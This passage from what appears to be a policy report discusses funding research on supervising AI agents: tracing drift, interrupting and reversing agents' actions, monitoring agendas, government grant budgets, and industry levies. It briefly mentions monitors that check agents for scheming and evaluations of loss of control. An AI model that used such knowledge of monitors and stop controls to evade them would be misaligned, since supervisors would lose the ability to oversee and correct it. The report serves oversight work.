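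The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, which draws on a 2026 workshop with the Brookings Institution, also calls for evaluations and sandboxes that test how agents interact. It proposes standard agent IDs and model registries too, which would help a supervisor work out whose agent did what. The IDs and registries depend more on agreement between firms than on research.

### Tracing drift

When the claims agent starts refusing more claims, the supervisor must decide whether to require a new assessment and which firm should fix the fault. Requiring firms to record versions and give notice of updates would solve much of this problem without research.

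Inria points out that changing web content can prevent a reliable audit, and that even the hardware running a model may affect its output. It proposes logging nearly everything, including every memory read and write, and fixing the model's random choices where possible. These steps would help investigators, but the logs would fill with customers' personal data.

A study could test how much of this logging investigators need. Researchers would make 60 copies of the claims agent and secretly change 40. They would replace the model in ten, reword the instructions in ten, alter the memory in ten and corrupt an outside data source for ten. One team of investigators would get only a compact record of each copy's decisions, and another would get the full trajectories. A team would succeed if it identified the right cause for at least 36 of the 40 changed copies and raised no more than one false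 alarm among the 20 unchanged ones. If both teams succeeded, supervisors could require the compact record and let firms delete the rest sooner.

### Stopping agents and reversing what they did

The decision is which actions an agent may take without approval. A two-hour delay makes most mistaken payments reversible, so nobody needs to fund a study of the claims agent's transfers. A delay is less practical for an agent that repairs live software or trades shares.

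Database engineers have long paired each step of a transaction with another that undoes it, such as a refund for a payment. It is unclear how well this works when an agent chooses its own steps, and some steps, such as sending an email to a stranger, cannot be undone. Inria considers robust technical controls limited in scope and is not confident that they will keep up with agents' growing abilities. It suggests that some risky uses may have to wait for better controls.

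Researchers could build a simulated company, interrupt agents at random moments in long tasks, and compare the company's records with what they should contain. They should include groups of agents and vary whether the agents know about the stop control. If 299 independent interruptions left no unrepaired effects, that would show, by the earlier arithmetic, that recovery fails less than once in 100 interruptions. The supervisor would also need a list of the actions that the method could not reverse, since those should require approval.

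### Three research agendas

Three organisations have published broader lists of open questions. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, published its agenda of 12 main questions and 45 subsidiary ones in September 2025. The questions are about understanding agents, assessing their effects and evaluating how policymakers could respond. Early ones include how people are likely to use agents and how agents differ from existing AI systems.

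Inria (2026) makes nine recommendations, ranked by urgency. Research comes third, after reducing dependence on a few suppliers and agreeing on a definition of agentic AI. Inria asks for short-term grants in targeted areas and access to state-of-the-art tools. It also suggests developing dedicated methods for supervision and testing, and using programmes such as Horizon Europe, the EU's main research fund, to study gaps in the law.

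In NIST's monitoring report, Rao and colleagues list 16 examples of open questions about why, what, when and how to monitor, and who should do it. The questions include who should fix the problems that monitoring finds, whether dates or events should trigger a new check, and how outsiders could test a system continuously instead of once.

All three agendas treat the evidence about AI in real use as inadequate and call for people outside the AI companies to help gather more. They differ on what to do in the meantime. Partnership on AI argued that slow adoption gave policymakers time to prepare, and wanted evidence before prescriptive rules. Nine months later, about a third of the 30 companies that Inria surveyed had agents in production, and nearly half were building prototypes. The sample is small, but the result seems to weaken the case for waiting, and Inria's paper calls for a definition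 and a legal review now.

Each agenda also leaves something out. Inria asks for fast grants without saying how much money they need or how long they should last. The NIST questions concern monitoring, so they barely cover how to reverse an agent's actions. Partnership on AI's summary doesn't rank its 57 questions by priority, which is a problem for a funder that can afford only a few.

The NIST questions also need narrowing before anyone could fund research on them. "What is the right cadence for monitoring?" has no general answer, but a researcher could find out how many weeks the error rate of an insurer's AI agent takes to settle after a model update. The supervisor could then require insurers to double-check the agent's decisions for that long.

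### What governments are paying for

Britain publishes the most detail about its research funding. In May 2024 it announced £8.5 million for research on systemic AI safety, according to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*. AISI chose 20 projects from more than 300 applications and offered each up to £200,000. AISI lists an Oxford project on evaluating and certifying agents that operate a computer, and the programme also covers whether agents collude without being designed to. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reports that a £5 million Challenge Fund followed in March 2025.

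The largest of these grant schemes is the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the scheme's funding at £27 million and says more than 800 groups applied. Most of this research is too general for a supervisor to use directly. One funded project, by the economists Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues, covers, among other things, what an AI system should remember or forget, which could eventually help with drift.

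Funding may not be steady. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) promised another funding round that summer, but its publication *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, although other academic grants should follow. In October the Treasury gave AISI an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (HM Treasury, 2026). The announcement doesn't say how much will go to work on agents. The same plan includes work towards a regulatory sandbox for agents that defend computer networks.

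The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of ambitious research, has a £49.8 million programme called Scaling Trust to develop ways for agents to deal with each other securely. ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026) earmarks about £10 million of this over three years for an Arena in which agents do business while other teams attack them. The first funded projects include tools for designing and checking the protocols that agents use. ARIA planned to open the Arena in October 2026, but its *Scaling Trust* page now gives early 2027.

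A smaller British project comes closer to testing what an employer would want to know. Computing & Business' *UK national security fund backs Conscium pilot to test AI agents* (2026) describes a pilot that will put agents among simulated colleagues and adversaries before deployment.

In the EU, ERA Portal Austria's *European Commission adopts main Horizon Europe Work Programme for 2026–2027* (2025) reports a two-year budget of €14 billion, including €90 million for AI in science. One topic, with an indicative budget of €38 million, is about agents. It had attracted 83 proposals by April 2026, according to Ideal-ist's *Next-Generation AI Agents for Real-World Applications in the Apply AI sectors*. As the title suggests, the topic is mainly about building and using agents.

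The AI Office's own tender is much smaller but much more useful to a supervisor. Werner (2025), in *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*, reports that bids were due in August 2025. Five of the six lots cover particular risks, including loss of control, and pay for evaluation tools that only the Commission can use. The sixth pays for software, cloud support and methods for testing models on complex agent tasks (European Commission, *Artificial Intelligence Act technical assistance*). Even if that lot took a third of the budget, it would get €3 million, less than a tenth of the Horizon money for agents.

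American spending on agents is harder to isolate. NIST promises research on agent identity and security evaluations, and the National Science Foundation supports open-source agent protocols, but the initiative's page gives no budget. Canada's AI Safety Institute and the research organisation CIFAR help to fund the Alignment Project, also without published amounts. Singapore contributes more visibly through joint tests and meetings than through budgets. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists staff from AISI, the AI Office, Inria and Partnership on AI as participants, so the main funders and agenda-writers have some contact.

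Sorting the published budgets by purpose shows how little of the money is for supervising agents.

| Main purpose | Programmes |
|---|---|
| Testing agents | ARIA's Arena (about £10 million); one lot of the AI Office's €9 million tender |
| Making agents secure | The rest of ARIA's Scaling Trust (about £40 million) |
| AI safety in general | AISI's systemic safety grants (£8.5 million), Challenge Fund (£5 million), Alignment Project (£27 million) and additional funding (£120 million) |
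| Building or using AI | Horizon's agents topic (€38 million) and AI in science call (€90 million) |

The budgets in the first row total less than £20 million, even including the whole EU tender, and are weighted towards security and dangerous abilities. No row has a separate budget for drift or reversal.

### Choosing a form of funding

| Form | Works best when | Main weakness | Best match among the four gaps |
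|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Nobody knows which method will work | The work may end with a paper | Rare failures |
| Tender | The authority can describe what it needs | The contract is hard to change | Drift |
| In-house laboratory | The work involves firms' secrets or regular repeats | Specialists are hard to hire | Interacting agents |
| Prize | Software can check who has won | Losing teams bear their own costs | Stopping and reversal |

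Grants can be quick. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* page gives a Challenge Fund timetable of about ten weeks from first application to decision. The institute then pays monthly in arrears, provided the researchers report on agreed milestones. This gives it a regular chance to ask for usable results, but payment in arrears can be difficult for a small group without savings. ARIA has funded exploratory projects that lasted only three months, from December 2025 to February 2026. That would be enough time for the splitting study on small agents, and a failure would cost little.

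A tender suits the drift study because the authority can specify the 60 copies, the records and the pass mark in advance. A tender would work badly for research on rare failures, because the authority would have to choose a method before knowing whether that method works. An in-house laboratory could host the sealed pricing agents suggested earlier.

Prizes can be cheap. Gray Swan's 2026 competition cost less than $5 in prize money for each successful attack. ARIA tentatively plans to offer £250,000 a quarter and £1 million a season. If 20 teams shared a quarter's money equally, each would get £12,500, which would not pay a professional engineer for long. Many competitors will therefore need to be motivated by the publicity or the £1 million.

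ARIA plans to score usefulness and security separately, because an agent that refuses to communicate with anyone is secure but useless. It also plans to publish the results and transcripts. Supervisors could learn a lot from these, but a competition shows what determined teams can achieve and provides little evidence of how often ordinary agents fail. That limitation matters less for reversal, where a prize could go to the tool that best restores the simulated company after random interruptions, and software could judge the entries.

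### Results that arrive too late

Even a small grant programme can be slow. Britain announced its systemic safety grants in May 2024. A year later, the AI Security Institute still described all 20 projects as being in their delivery period, and agents had changed a great deal in the meantime.

Benchmarks can go out of date even faster. The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in interactive environments, in March 2026. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), humans could solve every environment, while the best AI models scored under 1 per cent. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent using a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent on the standard set-up. ARC Prize verified the 100 per cent result, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

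If a funder had awarded a two-year grant in March to compare agents on this benchmark, the test would have been too hard to separate them at the start and, on the adapted set-up, too easy for the best one after eight months. Because of the gap of almost 30 points, the researchers would also have had to say which set-up they used before anyone could interpret a score. Even a perfect score wouldn't show a supervisor that an agent pays insurance claims correctly.

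Funders should therefore pay for ways of producing new tests, and expect to replace any particular set of tasks. ARIA's option to add or retire challenges every quarter is a good model. Funders could also reserve a fifth of a grant's budget for replacing tasks and require results every three months, even rough ones. The splitting and drift studies should stay useful longer, because they test methods that someone can repeat on the next model.

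### Access and the route into standards

Much of this research depends on the companies it examines. OpenAI provides £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, about a fifth, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Britain's new AI biosecurity laboratory relies on companies even more. It has £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in resources and services, rather than cash, from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026).

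Free access to models is valuable, and few universities could afford to buy as much. But researchers who will need the same company's credits next year have a reason to soften their criticism, and a company can replace a model halfway through a study. The funder should get the company's written promise to provide access to the same model version for the whole project and to let the researchers publish without its approval. The funder should also have the researchers repeat part of the work on a model with downloadable weights, which no company can withdraw. Contractors working for the AI Office could be in a stronger position, because the Office doesn't have to rely on a company's goodwill for access.

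Good findings can still fail to make it into a standard, partly because few academics can afford to sit on the committees that write them. Universities also tend to reward new papers more than test instructions. Setting aside 10 per cent of a £200,000 grant would pay for 50 days of a researcher's time at £400 a day, enough to draft a test procedure and defend it in committee. The funder could hold back the last payment until it receives the draft.

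The AI Office's tender has the opposite problem, because the tools it pays for are private. Secrecy protects the test but keeps national authorities and standards committees from learning how it works. The Office could publish the method and scoring rules while keeping the tasks secret.

### Whether companies should pay

An obvious objection to public funding is that AI companies create the risks and earn the money, so they should pay for the research. This is right for tests of their own products. A provider that wants to sell an agent ought to pay for its reliability runs, just as a carmaker pays for crash tests.

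Companies have less reason to fund shared methods. If one laboratory developed a better way to estimate rare failures, its competitors could use it for free, and it might first reveal problems in the laboratory's own model. Companies do pay for some shared research. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports 11 grants worth more than $5 million in total, after calls that included agent evaluation. One grant went to Apollo Research for monitors that check agents for scheming. But firms can stop voluntary funding when it becomes inconvenient, and they choose which research to support.

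A compulsory levy would make companies pay for research without letting them choose it. A levy of 0.1 per cent on providers with combined European AI sales of €20 billion would raise €20 million a year. That would roughly double the published budgets for testing agents within a year. Legislators could exempt small firms, and an independent panel could award the money for research on questions proposed by supervisors.

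A research levy would have precedents. Britain's FCA is funded by fees from the firms it regulates, and the EU's Digital Services Act lets the Commission charge very large platforms for the cost of supervising them. But the Act caps each fee at 0.05 per cent of the provider's worldwide net income, so a company that makes a loss pays nothing. A fast-growing AI laboratory can make losses for years, so a research levy should be based on sales.

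Providers would pass some of the levy on to customers such as the insurer. Because the fund would grow with the industry's sales, its managers may become reluctant to support research that could reduce those sales. The levy would also need legislation, but the studies described here are cheap enough to start with public money in the meantime. Checking the splitting method would cost $20,000, about what an authority would spend on running the reliability tests for a single agent.
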